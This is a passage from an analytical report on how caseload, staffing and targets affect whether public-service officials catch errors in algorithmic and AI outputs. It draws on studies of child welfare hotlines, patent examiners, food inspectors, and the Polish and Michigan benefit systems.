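The civil servants in the third experiment answered in February 2021, weeks after the Dutch government resigned over a scandal in which tax officials relied on a discriminatory algorithm to select benefit claimants for investigation. A third of the participants mentioned the scandal when the researchers asked for an example of a government using algorithms. Among the 498 who hadn't known that public bodies used algorithms, the difference between the two sources was smaller and not significant (6.9% compared with 8.8%). The civil servants'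 caution may have been a reaction to the news, and it could fade.

### When advice matches a hunch

The second Dutch experiment also tested whether people follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Citizens followed the low score more often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (12.3%) than when she had a typically Dutch one (8.6%). This effect was significant only by a one-sided test, and it was about as likely with human advice as with the algorithm's. Civil servants followed the low score less often when the teacher had a Moroccan surname (5.0%) than when she had a Dutch one (8.3%). Any claim that officials accept AI advice when it confirms their prejudices therefore rests on the results for citizens.

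In *Just like I thought*, Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen looked at professional judgment instead of stereotypes. They asked 124 Dutch police officers how they would intercept suspects fleeing from a burglary, a cash machine robbery or a stabbing. In each scenario, a simulated AI system recommended one of two places to wait. The researchers had interviewed other officers to find out which place police would usually prefer. After a cash machine robbery, for example, police would expect the suspects to head for the motorway in a fast car.

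Officers trusted the AI more when it recommended the place that police would usually choose, rating their trust at about 5.3 out of 7, compared with between 4.7 and 5.0 when it recommended the other place. Explanations made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that police don't trust AI blindly and are more prone to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already thinks.

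That conclusion goes somewhat further than the results. Officers rated their trust in a recommendation above 4, the midpoint of the scale, even when it contradicted the usual police view. Each additional point of trust was associated with about 28% higher odds of following the AI, so a difference of 0.4 points would correspond to only about 10% higher odds. The published analysis also leaves out a group of officers who saw no recommendation, so it doesn't show how much the AI changed officers' choices.

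Neither place was objectively correct, so officers couldn't accept or catch an error in the usual sense. Still, the result suggests that officials are most likely to miss errors that match what they already believe. For example, a visa officer who already suspects an applicant may have no reason to question a wrong risk score that supports the suspicion. A heavy workload could make this worse if officials only have time to check surprising outputs, though the police experiment didn't test that. *Even explanations will not help in trusting [this] fundamentally biased system* (2025) tested predictive policing advice on 12 police officers and 180 members of the public. It also found confirmation bias, and no form of explanation helped people judge when to trust the system.

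Interviews with officials gave similar results. In *From satisficing to artificing*, Snow found that officials most often combined algorithmic tools with their own judgment. Some ignored the tools, and few deferred to them. But interviews are a poor way to detect automation bias, because people who have stopped checking may not know it. For example, the medical students who opened the right drug reference and still missed the danger would probably have said they had checked.

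### Child welfare workers and a faulty score

A software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, let researchers see how officials respond to wrong scores in real cases. Workers on the county's child welfare hotline decide whether to send an investigator to a family after someone reports abuse or neglect. Since August 2016, a statistical model has given them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from government records. The highest-risk cases are labeled "mandatory", and workers need a supervisor's approval to leave one uninvestigated.

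For a time, the system fed some wrong data into the model, often zeros in place of the true values. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores and compared them with the ones workers had seen. Their data covered 11,802 reports from before and after the tool's introduction.

Workers investigated 66% of all reports labelled mandatory, but only 57% of those mislabelled as mandatory. They therefore overrode wrong labels more often than correct ones, even though each override required a supervisor's approval. They were even better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and around 30% of the rest.

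Follow-up visits suggest that these were good decisions. When workers investigated a report whose score of 11 to 15 was too low, the agency later provided services to the family more than half the time, compared with 15% for other reports in that range. This evidence matters because a "wrong" score here only means one the model would not have produced with the right data. Even with that data, the model could have been mistaken about the child.

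Wrong scores may still have influenced workers. They investigated 57% of the families with a mistaken mandatory label, compared with about 45% of families overall. The label may have caused some of those investigations, although families close to the threshold were probably at higher risk than average anyway. Workers also showed little sign of correcting scores that were too high, except among the highest scores.

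The workers may have found it easier to catch scores that were too low because they had heard the allegation themselves. A caller who describes a frightened child gives the worker a reason to doubt a score of 4. The call might not contradict a score of 16, since a family can have a troubling history that the caller doesn't know about. In most casework, omissions are harder to notice than false alarms, but here the call gave workers the information that was missing from the score.

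Workers could also have made these decisions while paying little attention to the scores. They investigated families who should have had the mandatory label at about the same rate whatever score appeared on the screen. They may have caught the errors, or they may have relied on the call and the records from the start. The share of such families investigated rose from 58% before the tool's introduction to 71% afterwards, but if the displayed score made no difference, it is hard to say that the score caused the rise.

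De-Arteaga and colleagues think the workers did well partly because they could still see the original records, had time to inspect them, and had learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. All three advantages could disappear in an overloaded office, where staff have less time and experienced people leave. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), another study of child abuse hotline workers, found that less experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than those of senior workers who had done the job without the tool. This is a reason to worry about agencies with high staff turnover, although it doesn't prove that newcomers accepted more errors, since closer agreement with a good score can be an improvement.

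### A randomised trial in Colorado

The best evidence that officials can benefit from a predictive score without simply following it comes from a trial in a large Colorado county. *Better Together?* (Grimon and Mills, 2025) describes the trial, which ran from November 2020 to March 2022 and covered 4,681 children. Teams of about five social workers met each weekday morning to decide which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For a random half of families, the teams could see a score from 1 to 20 that predicted how likely a child was to enter foster care within two years.

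The teams recorded the score in at least 73% of the cases where they could see it. Children in those families later had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries, although that result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.068). A broader index of hospital visits associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations, which was significant (p = 0.046). The teams didn't investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring children more often. They seem to have become better at identifying children who needed a visit for reasons the score didn't capture.

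Grimon and Mills suggest that the score saved teams the work of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation. Meeting notes support this. Teams more often mentioned who had custody, other children in the home, and whether the family's situation had changed when they had the score. Almost all the improvement came in complicated cases, such as those where the notes expressed uncertainty or the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes.

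This fits the mathematical result of Boyacı and colleagues, in which an accurate machine handles part of a problem and gives people a reason to think harder about the rest. It also suggests that AI could relieve mental load without making people careless. But the trial did not include known errors in the scores, so it can't show how many wrong scores the teams would have accepted. Staff also did not have to investigate when a score was high, and managers had trained them not to decide by the score alone.

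The teams had more protection against wrong advice than most caseworkers. Five people who discuss a case for 15 minutes spend 75 minutes of staff time on it, and any of them can object, whereas a benefits officer with 20 minutes for a file has no colleague there to do so. The trial also left out 544 children whose cases went to an overflow meeting, because the teams there didn't use the tool. If those teams were under more pressure, they responded by ignoring the score instead of relying on it, but the way the meetings worked may fully explain why they didn't use it.

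Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied transcripts of similar discussions in *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?* They found that child welfare workers ignored mid-range scores and paid attention to very high or very low ones. When the workers disagreed with a score, they said it put too much weight on the past and lacked context, and they rarely changed a decision to match it. If extreme scores attract the most attention, errors in them may be the most dangerous, although the Allegheny workers did correct some of the highest ones.

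### Why chatbots misled people more than scores did

De-Arteaga and colleagues point out that researchers have mostly found automation bias in diagnostic tasks, where a correct answer exists, and reluctance to use algorithms in tasks that involve predicting people's behaviour. The public service studies fit this pattern. A caseworker who is unsure whether a client can deduct a bus fare may assume that the chatbot's answer is correct. But a social worker can't look up whether a child will come to harm, and may feel that their own judgement is as good as a formula's prediction.

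The form of the output probably matters too. A risk score of 14 is obviously incomplete, so a caseworker has to look elsewhere to understand the family, whereas a chatbot's paragraph about the deduction rules looks like a finished answer. Agencies increasingly buy AI tools that produce summaries, drafts and answers, so the Los Angeles experiment is a better guide to these tools than the studies of risk scores. But the experiment shows what happens when people don't look anything up, and how often they would look things up at work depends partly on how much time they have.

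None of the five main studies can settle that, because none varied workload.

| Study | Did it include known errors? | What people could check against | Was workload varied or measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles chatbot test | Yes | Their own memory | Not varied; measured time and reported effort |
| Dutch teacher scores | No | A written evaluation on the same screen | Neither |
| Dutch police scenarios | No | A map and their own experience | Neither |
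| Allegheny hotline | Yes, from the software fault | The call and the family's records | Neither |
| Colorado trial | No | The allegation, the records and colleagues | Not varied; measured length of discussion |

These studies show that people in public service work can over-rely on AI and can also resist it. They provide no direct evidence that an official accepts more wrong outputs with 90 cases than with 60. For evidence on workload, an agency has to rely on the laboratory experiments, in which the pressure lasted minutes or hours and the participants mostly did other kinds of work.

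Records like Allegheny's could provide a more direct test. Because the recalculated scores show which labels were wrong, researchers could compare how often workers overrode wrong labels on the hotline's busy and quiet days. Workers overrode 43% of them on average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 43% to 33%, researchers would need about 365 wrongly labelled reports from each type of day. They would also have to check whether busy days brought more serious calls, which workers would be right to investigate regardless of the label.

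## How caseloads, targets and staffing set the time for checking

Caseworkers rarely decide alone how long to spend checking an AI output. Their office sets the number of cases each person must finish, and they check outputs in whatever time is left after the rest of their work. The time available to patent examiners and food inspectors has varied for years, and their records show that a shortage of time changes officials' decisions even without AI.

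### From a backlog to minutes per case

A hypothetical office receives 600 cases a day and has 50 caseworkers, each with 420 minutes for casework. Each caseworker therefore handles 12 cases a day, with 35 minutes per case. Reading the file and entering data take 18 minutes, which leaves 17 for checking the AI output.

The office also has a backlog of 24,000 cases, and a minister promises to clear it in 60 working days. Clearing it adds 400 cases a day, so each caseworker now has 20 a day and 21 minutes for each. Reading and data entry still take 18 minutes, which leaves 3 for checking. The daily caseload has risen by 67%, and checking time per case has fallen by 82%. Losing 20 of the office's 50 caseworkers would reduce checking time by the same amount, even without a backlog.

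With T minutes in the day, n cases and f minutes of other work on each case, the time left to check each one is

T ÷ n − f.

Because f doesn't shrink as caseloads rise, each extra case takes a larger share of the checking time than the one before. Going from 12 to 13 cases a day shortens each check by 2.7 minutes, or about 16%. Going from 20 to 21 shortens it by only one minute, but that is a third of the time for each check.

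Suppose the office buys an AI tool that cuts reading and data entry by 10 minutes a case. Caseworkers then have 27 minutes for each check if the target stays at 12 cases, but 6 minutes if managers raise it to 30.

| Cases a day | Minutes per case | Reading and data entry | Left for checking each case | Total checking in the day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12, without the tool | 35 | 18 | 17 | 204 |
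| 20, without the tool | 21 | 18 | 3 | 60 |
| 12, with the tool | 35 | 8 | 27 | 324 |
| 20, with the tool | 21 | 8 | 13 | 260 |
| 30, with the tool | 14 | 8 | 6 | 180 |

At 30 cases, caseworkers still spend three hours a day on checking, nearly as much as they did at 12 cases without the tool. That time is spread over two and a half times as many cases, so a manager who asked only how much of the day they spent checking would get a misleadingly reassuring answer.

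The table also shows how many staff the tool can replace. To handle 600 cases a day with the original 17-minute check, the office needs 36 caseworkers instead of 50. If each caseworker handles 30 cases a day, it needs only 20. Cutting staff to 36 uses up all the time the tool saves, so any deeper cut shortens the checks.

How much harm this does depends on whether the caseworker knows the file. In the checking-time model described earlier, six minutes of checking would catch 83% of errors and three minutes would catch 59%. But if the tool saves the ten minutes by having the caseworker read a summary instead of the file, the caseworker must use some of the six minutes to open the file and find the right page before comparing it with the summary.

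### How front-line officials ration their effort

Offices had this problem long before AI. In *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980), the political scientist Michael Lipsky described teachers, police officers, welfare workers and other officials who deal directly with the public. They have wide discretion but too little time to do the job as the rules describe it, and most of their clients can't go elsewhere. Lipsky argued that they respond by rationing their effort: they make people wait, favour cases that are likely to turn out well, and routinely sort people into familiar types. Over thousands of cases, these habits become the policy that the public actually experiences.

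One shortcut Lipsky described is rubber-stamping, in which an official adopts someone else's judgement of a client. Before AI, officials could do this only if a colleague or another agency had already judged the client. An AI tool can supply a judgement for every file, so the shortcut is always available.

Lipsky thought that demand for a public service tends to grow to meet the supply, so more resources may not end the rationing. If an AI tool halves the time an enquiry takes, more people may enquire, and the caseworker may be no less busy.

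Lipsky's account explains why officials take shortcuts but not which ones they take. A busy caseworker could save time by ignoring the AI tool, as the overflow teams in the Colorado child welfare trial may have done, or by checking only the outputs that look risky, as some of the medical students may have done. The choice probably depends on which shortcut takes the least work and carries the least risk for the caseworker.

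### What it costs to disagree

Accepting an AI output often takes one click, but overriding it may mean writing an explanation and finding a supervisor to approve the change. One British immigration enforcement tool requires officials to explain their decision only when they reject its recommendation. This extra work reduces the time left for checking. In the 20-case day without the time-saving tool, a caseworker has 60 minutes for checking. If the AI output is wrong in two cases and each override takes 12 minutes, a caseworker who corrects both has 36 minutes left, or less than two minutes a case, while a colleague who notices neither error still has the full 60.

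An override also exposes the caseworker to blame. Suppose that passing a wrong output costs the caseworker B in blame, that wrongly overriding a correct one costs E, and that any override costs c in extra work. The caseworker gains by overriding only if they think the chance that the output is wrong is greater than

(c + E) ÷ (B + E).

If a caseworker scores accepting a wrong recommendation and overriding a correct one as equally bad, at 10 each, and an override takes no extra work, the caseworker needs to be 50% sure that the system is wrong before overriding it. This threshold rises to 60% if the extra work scores 2 on the same scale. It rises to 80% if the caseworker can also say that the system recommended the decision, and this halves the blame for accepting an error. On a busy day the same paperwork might score 4, because other cases are waiting, and the threshold would then be 93%.

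These invented numbers illustrate a problem that most experiments on automation bias leave out. A caseworker could check the output, conclude that it is probably wrong and follow it anyway. More time to check would do little for this caseworker, because the obstacle comes after the check.

Officials sometimes override an algorithm even when doing so is harder than following it. Child welfare workers in Allegheny County overrode 43% of the labels that wrongly made an investigation mandatory, even though they needed a supervisor's approval each time. After a public scandal over an algorithm, officials may also fear being blamed for following a computer more than for contradicting it.

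### What managers can see

Managers can count finished files every week, but they may not learn about a wrong decision until an appeal succeeds months later. This gives them a reason to manage by output even if they care about accuracy.

Suppose one caseworker lets an AI error through in 3% of cases, and a faster colleague does so in 6%. Their manager would see the difference in speed in weekly figures. But to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference in errors, the manager would have to audit about 745 files from each caseworker. At five files a month from each, that would take more than 12 years.

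Accuracy is much easier to measure for a whole team. Five files a month from each of 50 caseworkers gives 250 audited files a month, so an office could compare its error rates in busy and quiet quarters. Whether it does depends on what senior managers count as success. In *Adopt, Innovate, Transform*, a report for the British think tank the Fabian Society, Otto and Donaghy (2026) point out that the UK public sector has no agreed definition of productivity. They argue that the government's measures don't properly distinguish doing the same work with less money from a real gain in productivity. An office that cut its checks from 17 minutes to 3 would look more efficient on a measure that counted only cases and staff.

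### Patent examiners who lose time with each promotion

The best evidence that a lasting shortage of time changes official decisions comes from the US Patent and Trademark Office, which gives examiners less time per application as they are promoted. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) used this rule in *Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* to study what happens when the same examiner has to work faster.

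A patent examiner at grade GS-7 gets 45.1 hours to review each application on artificial intelligence, while one at GS-14 gets 23.4 hours. For compound tools, one of the simplest fields, the allowance falls from 19.7 hours to 10.2 between the same grades. Each promotion cuts an examiner's allowance by roughly 10% to 15%, and the patent office enforces the allowances through a quota that it monitors every two weeks.

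Frakes and Wasserman followed about 9,000 patent examiners through more than a million applications decided between 2002 and 2012. They compared each examiner's decisions at different grades, which removes the effect of lasting differences in strictness between examiners. Supervisors generally assign applications at random within a technical team, so promoted examiners were not simply receiving better inventions.

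Examiners granted a larger share of applications after every promotion. Their grant rate was 18.6 percentage points higher at GS-14 than at GS-7, or 10.3 points higher after adjustment for years of experience. Examiners granted 68% of all applications in the study.

They also did less of the most time-consuming work, searching less for earlier inventions and making fewer refusals for obviousness. To show that an invention is obvious, an examiner usually has to piece together several earlier documents that each cover part of it. Finding an omission in an AI summary can take similar work.

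A higher grant rate could be an improvement if examiners had previously refused good applications. To test this, Frakes and Wasserman looked at inventions whose owners had also applied to the European and Japanese patent offices, which have similar rules and spend more on each application. The inventions that US examiners approved once they had less time were less likely to receive patents from those offices. This suggests that the extra US patents included weak ones, although careful examiners at different offices can also disagree about an invention.

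Besides changing the time examiners get, the last two promotions, to partial and then full signatory authority, let them approve some or all of their own work without a colleague's review, which could also make them more lenient. But less supervision can't explain most of the rise in grant rates, because 14.8 of the 18.6 points came before examiners gained this authority, or 6.6 of the 10.3 points in the analysis that adjusts for experience.

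Hurried examiners became more likely to grant patents, rather than simply making more mistakes in both directions. Under US law, an examiner who can't set out a reason for refusal has to grant the patent. Frakes and Wasserman note that a grant requires essentially no justification, while even a vague refusal takes longer to write. A weak refusal also invites a reply from the applicant, which the examiner then has to spend time answering.

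The same pressure could operate wherever an AI output stands unless the caseworker writes a reason to reject it. The effect would be harder to see than in patents, because the easy decision would change from case to case. If a tool recommended refusal in some cases and approval in others, hurried caseworkers might wrongly refuse and wrongly approve more people without changing the overall approval rate. An agency that monitored only that rate would miss the extra errors.

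The comparison is limited because an examiner who grants a patent too easily has failed to find evidence against it, whereas a caseworker who follows a wrong AI output has also been given a reason to believe it. Time pressure could therefore have a stronger effect with AI, or a weaker one if the output points to the relevant evidence and so makes checking quicker. Still, the study covers a decade of real decisions, so it is good evidence that people don't fully adapt to having less time.

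### Food inspectors late in the day

Patent examiners lose time over years, but officials can also run short of time within a single day. Ibanez and Toffel (2020), in *How Scheduling Can Bias Quality Assessment*, studied food safety inspectors, who visit restaurants and other businesses and record violations of hygiene rules. If an inspector misses a violation or doesn't write it up, the report doesn't show it.

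The analysis covered 12,017 inspections, which lasted 63 minutes on average. It compared different visits by the same inspector to the same establishment, and adjusted for the time of day in case kitchens are cleaner at some hours. Inspectors recorded 3.73% fewer violations for each hour they had already spent inspecting that day, or about 14% fewer after four hours, based on results Ibanez and Toffel report in the article's supplement.

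Inspectors also recorded 5.0% fewer violations when a visit might keep them at work past their usual finishing time. The average visit produced 2.4 violations, so this is about one unrecorded violation in every eight such visits. The effects are small compared with those in the patent study, but the inspectors' working conditions also changed much less.

The two effects seem to have different causes. When a visit threatened to run late, inspectors finished it 4.3% faster but recorded about as many violations per hour, so they were probably cutting the visit short to get home. As the hours of inspecting added up, they worked faster but recorded fewer violations per hour, which looks more like fatigue. A smaller caseload would help with both problems, while letting inspectors finish a visit the next morning would help only with the rush to get home.

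Inspectors may keep up the most important checks when they risk finishing late. That risk reduced the number of minor violations they recorded by 6.3%, but had no detectable effect on critical ones, which contribute more directly to illness. Long hours of inspecting seemed to affect both kinds, though the evidence for critical violations was weaker. The inspectors' form marks which violations are critical, but an AI summary usually has no similar guide to what matters most.

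The results do not seem to come from inspectors leaving the cleanest restaurants until last. In an earlier version of the study, *Assessing the Quality of Quality Assessment* (2017), Ibanez and Toffel found that the establishments inspectors visited when they risked finishing late had more violations at their previous inspection than the others did (3.1 on average, compared with 2.3). The effect of finishing late is still the less secure of the two effects. In that version, it was no longer statistically significant when Ibanez and Toffel adjusted for each hour of the day separately, perhaps because visits that run late nearly all happen at the same hours.

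The study also found that inspectors looked harder after visiting a place that had become noticeably worse since its previous inspection, recording about 8% more violations at the next place they visited. A noticeable improvement had no detectable effect. This fits Parasuraman and Manzey's attention account.

The article's best-known figure is that inspectors could detect 11% more violations if managers removed the effects of the daily schedule and doubled the effect of a bad previous inspection. Most of that gain is unrelated to workload. In the 2017 version, removing the effect of earlier inspections that day would have added 3.1% to recorded violations, and removing the effect of finishing late would have added 1.4%.

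Managers can see inspectors' reports, which may limit how far standards slip. Ibanez and Toffel contrast their study with earlier research on healthcare workers, who followed handwashing rules less and less over a shift. Handwashing is a secondary task that colleagues mostly don't see, much like checking an AI output in an office with a production target.

Their review of other research also found that people tend to work faster when their workload rises. Reading and data entry for a case might take 15 minutes in a busy week instead of 18, which would leave more time for checking. But long periods of excessive work can make people slower, so an office that relied on its staff to speed up might gain time at first and lose it later.

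### Who gets which case

A caseworker with 12 difficult files has less time for checking than one with 12 easier files. Agencies have begun to use algorithms to assign cases, partly to make workloads fairer. *Automated Assignment and Bureaucrat Productivity* (Ferreira and Cermeño León, 2026) describes how Peru's environmental enforcement agency tested this in a randomised trial.

The agency decides whether to fine companies that break environmental rules. It must decide within nine months of notifying a company of the charges, or drop the case. It can extend this deadline once, by three months. In 2023 it hired dozens of temporary analysts to help clear a large backlog. Team leaders had always assigned cases to analysts, and managers worried that this made workloads uneven and let urgent cases expire.

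The agency developed an algorithm that assigned cases according to their complexity, their risk of expiring and the time each stage should take. In the trial, 56 analysts received lists from the algorithm and 39 received cases their managers had chosen. Together they handled 1,405 cases.

Analysts with the algorithm's lists were about 5 percentage points less likely to finish a case by the end of the year, after adjustment for differences between the analysts and cases. Without adjustment, they finished 38% of cases on time, compared with 44% for analysts whose managers chose their cases. The adjusted estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance (p = 0.07 in one test), so the true effect could be close to zero, but the trial provides no evidence that the algorithm sped up the work.

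The researchers found no clear effect on quality, measured by the size of fines, how often companies appealed and how appeals turned out. They could observe these outcomes only for cases that had progressed far enough, so the results rule out a large drop in quality more reliably than a small one. They had also planned to count the corrections that analysts' work needed, which would have come closer to measuring careful checking, but could not.

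The number of cases per analyst varied about as much with the algorithm as without it, although Ferreira and Cermeño León describe the algorithm as evening out workloads. Analysts averaged 14.9 cases with the algorithm (standard deviation 5.4) and 14.7 without it (standard deviation 5.7). The algorithm may have balanced the expected hours of work better than the number of cases, but the published figures don't show that.

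The most likely explanation for the slowdown is that managers had information about their staff that the algorithm lacked. They tended to give complex cases to experienced analysts, a pattern that mostly disappeared when the algorithm assigned them. The slowdown also seemed to be concentrated in complex cases, although that result was weak and a separate analysis found no significant difference. Managers in the trial supervised fewer analysts than usual, which may have improved their choices.

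The trial also tested a mild form of target by giving a random selection of cases suggested completion dates. Analysts were about 4 points more likely to finish those cases on time, perhaps partly because they put them ahead of cases without dates. A target for finished cases could similarly draw effort away from work that has no target, including checking.

The algorithm didn't advise analysts on how to decide a case, so the trial provides no direct evidence on over-reliance, but it is relevant to how much time analysts have for checking. An inexperienced analyst with a complex file needs longer to read it and so has less time left to check anything. An office that gave every analyst the same number of files could leave its least experienced staff with the least time for checking, and they may also be the people most inclined to follow an AI output.

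### Cutting staff while adding AI

The British government is trying to cut costs and introduce AI at the same time. Otto and Donaghy report that the chancellor has promised to reduce public sector running costs by 15% by the end of the decade, and previously suggested that savings could cut 10,000 jobs. The tax authority, HM Revenue and Customs, already uses AI to analyse documents for signs of fraud and to monitor its customer service.

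A 15% cut to the caseworkers in the example above would leave each with about 30 minutes per case instead of 35. The time for checking would fall from 17 minutes to just under 12, a loss of 31%, unless a tool saved at least five minutes on other work. Otto and Donaghy argue that productivity usually dips when an organisation introduces new technology and rises only later. If staff leave as soon as the agency buys the tool, those who remain have to learn it, correct its early mistakes and cover for their former colleagues before it has saved them any time.

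Otto and Donaghy recommend that the government accept higher costs at first and cut them only once the new systems are stable. They also warn that extra capacity can fill up with extra work, which they call the "M25 problem" after the motorway around London, where new lanes attract new traffic. Lipsky makes a similar point about demand. Both arguments are plausible, but Otto and Donaghy did not measure either effect in an office that had introduced AI.

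Official estimates of time savings can hide a reduction in checking. Otto and Donaghy cite a 2024 study led by the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, which calculated that saving one minute on each complex government transaction would free about 1,200 person-years of work a year. A tool could save that minute by filling in a form, but staff could save it just as easily by checking for one minute less, and the measured saving would be the same.

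Staff have mixed views of AI. In August and September 2025, Otto and Donaghy surveyed 2,067 members of the FDA, a trade union for managers and professionals in public service, with the union's support. Of those who had encountered AI at work, 58% called the experience positive and 14% negative. Among all respondents, 41% wanted their department to adopt AI faster and 34% disagreed.

Among respondents who had not used AI to improve how their team worked, 30% said they didn't have time to. One described a department "stretched so thin no-one is able to do their jobs properly" after staff cuts. Staff this stretched may have little time to learn where a tool tends to go wrong, which would make their checks less effective as well as shorter.

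Of the 1,087 respondents who explained their concerns about AI, 56% described what might happen in future, and only 3% described something that had already gone wrong. Most of those incidents (about 25) involved mistakes that nobody had checked for. One respondent had sent AI-generated text back to a colleague who had clearly not read it in full.

This could mean that unchecked errors are rare or that people rarely notice them, and a survey can't distinguish the two. Union members who chose to respond may differ from other staff, and many were managers who don't decide individual cases. The survey also didn't compare busy teams with quieter ones, so it can't show whether workload caused the 25 reported unchecked mistakes. The colleague who passed on unread text may have been too busy to read it, or may have trusted the tool.

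## Benefits and welfare offices

Governments have given benefits staff automated outputs for more than a decade, often while cutting jobs or trying to clear a backlog. Showing that workload made staff accept wrong outputs would require records of which outputs were wrong, how much time staff had and how often they overrode the system. None of the cases below has all three. In several, offices had heavy workloads and made wrong decisions, but some of the errors came from a bad rule, and others got through because nobody reviewed the decision.

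### Poland's unemployment profiles

From 2014 to 2019, Polish job centres used a computer program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help each person could apply for. The legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas explained the procedure in *Profiling the unemployed* (2018), an article for HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet. The program used 24 pieces of information, such as age, disability and time out of work, and gave each a score from 0 to 8. It put 2% of people in profile I, 65% in profile II and 33% in profile III. The designers intended the result as advice for the clerk, who was supposed to make the final decision.

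Clerks reportedly changed fewer than 1 in 100 profiles, partly because they lacked time. Whether this proves over-reliance depends on how many profiles were wrong. Suppose clerks changed 1% of profiles. If 20% of profiles were wrong, they left at least 95% of the mistakes uncorrected. If 5% were wrong, they left at least 80% uncorrected, but if only 1% were wrong, they may have corrected them all.

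A questionnaire this crude was probably wrong about more than 1% of people, so some over-reliance is likely. But nobody had an independent record of the right profile for each person, and the state kept the scoring rules secret until a court forced their release. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska note in *Are the algorithms misleading?* that restricted access makes such algorithms hard to assess.

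The override rate also misses any disagreement clerks expressed earlier in the process. *Changing social citizenship through information technology* reports that clerks asked open-ended questions and then picked the closest answer from a fixed list, which the ministry advised them to hide from the unemployed person. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers. Niklas reports that some clerks adjusted the profile to suit what the person wanted. A clerk who did this by choosing a convenient answer would have had nothing to override and would have appeared in the records as agreeing with the computer.

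Other clerks treated the computer as the final decision-maker, while some used the profile as one part of a broader assessment. The rules also made profiles difficult to change, so even a clerk with plenty of time might have left a doubtful one alone. The Polish evidence shows both a lack of time and a very low override rate, but not that one caused the other. Researchers would need to compare busy and quiet job centres under the same rules to separate the effect of time pressure from the effect of the rules.

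The government had acknowledged problems with the system by 2018 and said it planned changes. It abolished profiling in June 2019. According to *Profiling help for an unemployed person*, profiling had become a routine procedure, and job centre employees complained that each profile limited the help they could offer. Staff almost never changed a profile, but evidently not all of them were convinced that the system worked.

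### Michigan's fraud findings

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MiDAS to identify fraud and set penalties. MiDAS made some findings alone and others with some staff involvement. The agency later reviewed both groups, which allows a rare comparison between fully automated decisions and those that involved a person.

The system flagged 53,633 cases, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). The state first reviewed 22,427 of them, which the computer had decided alone, and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%, according to Michigan Building Trades, a construction union body. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* reports that records obtained by the Detroit Free Press pointed to a fault in importing data, so the system often accused people without all the information it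 needed.

The agency then began reviewing about 28,000 fraud findings that had involved staff. By May 2017 it had reviewed 14,454 and reversed 47.5% of those, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017).

The figures don't establish that staff halved the error rate, or that they still accepted a great many false accusations, because the agency reviewed only findings of fraud. Any accusations that staff had dismissed at the time would be missing. Suppose staff received 1,000 accusations, of which 930 were false, and upheld all 70 true ones. If they also upheld 63 false ones, a later review would reverse about 47.5% of their findings, even though they had caught 93% of the system's errors. The reversal rate would be the same if only 47.5% of the accusations had been false and staff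 had upheld every accusation they received.

The agency's reasons for the reversals are more informative.

| Reason for reversal | Share of reversals | Share of all staff-handled cases reviewed |
|---|---|---|
| The agency had averaged wages over a quarter | 72% | 34% |
| The claimant supplied new information | 15% | 7% |
| Information arrived after the decision | 7.5% | 4% |
| There had been no overpayment | 5% | 2% |
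| An appeal body sent the case back | 0.5% | 0.2% |

(The last column follows from the agency's figures.)

Most of the reversals came from a bad rule, which spread a person's wages evenly across every week of the quarter. Suppose someone earned $5,200 in the first four weeks of a 13-week quarter, lost the job, and claimed benefits for the other nine. Under the rule, the person appeared to have earned $400 in each week of the claim. The US Department of Labor later disallowed averaging as proof that a claimant had worked. A caseworker who followed the agency's practice would have reached the same wrong finding even with plenty of time to review the file.

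More time might have helped in the cases where a claimant later supplied new information, because a caseworker could have tried harder to reach that person at the start. The cases with no overpayment are the most likely to have contained an error that checking the file would reveal. Together, these two groups make up about 10% of the cases reviewed. This figure is only a rough guide to what hurried staff missed, because the agency recorded why it reversed each finding but not how the original mistake happened.

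Michigan reportedly laid off about a third of the unemployment agency's staff around the time the system started. Those who remained may well have had less time to question an accusation, but the two reversal rates can't show this because the agency did not assign cases to staff at random and the published figures don't separate busy months from quiet ones. The 93% figure is not evidence of automation bias, because no caseworker accepted those outputs.

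The agency stopped making fraud findings automatically in August 2015 and said that only trained staff would make them. Wanda Stokes, who directed its parent body, the Michigan Talent Investment Agency, spoke of "serious problems from the past". The parent body later announced refunds of more than $20.8 million. In an explainer on a separate $20 million settlement, the University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) says about 40,000 people were wrongly accused. That is probably too high, since the agency gave 40,000 as the total number of people with fraud findings in the period, and it upheld more than half of the staff-handled cases it had reviewed by May 2017.

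Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, made the same mistake with averages. It spread a person's annual income evenly over the year's fortnights and treated the result as evidence that the person had been overpaid. Staff had previously investigated income mismatches, often by asking employers for pay records. Robodebt largely removed that step and left benefit recipients to prove the calculation wrong. The government conceded in 2019 that averaging alone could not lawfully establish a debt, and it later repaid or cancelled debts for hundreds of thousands of people. Robodebt is a poor example of automation bias because the government had largely removed the human check, rather than leaving staff to do it under time pressure.

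### Summaries of veterans' medical records

Staff at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) use AI output to make decisions and face a long queue of cases. The VA paid over $195 billion to more than 6.9 million veterans and family members in the 2025 fiscal year, according to *VA Disability Benefits* (Thomas, 2026), testimony by the chief scientist of the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. A veteran's file can run to thousands of pages. A tool called Automated Decision Support searches the file and federal records, then compiles a summary sheet for the rater, the employee who sets the veteran's disability rating.

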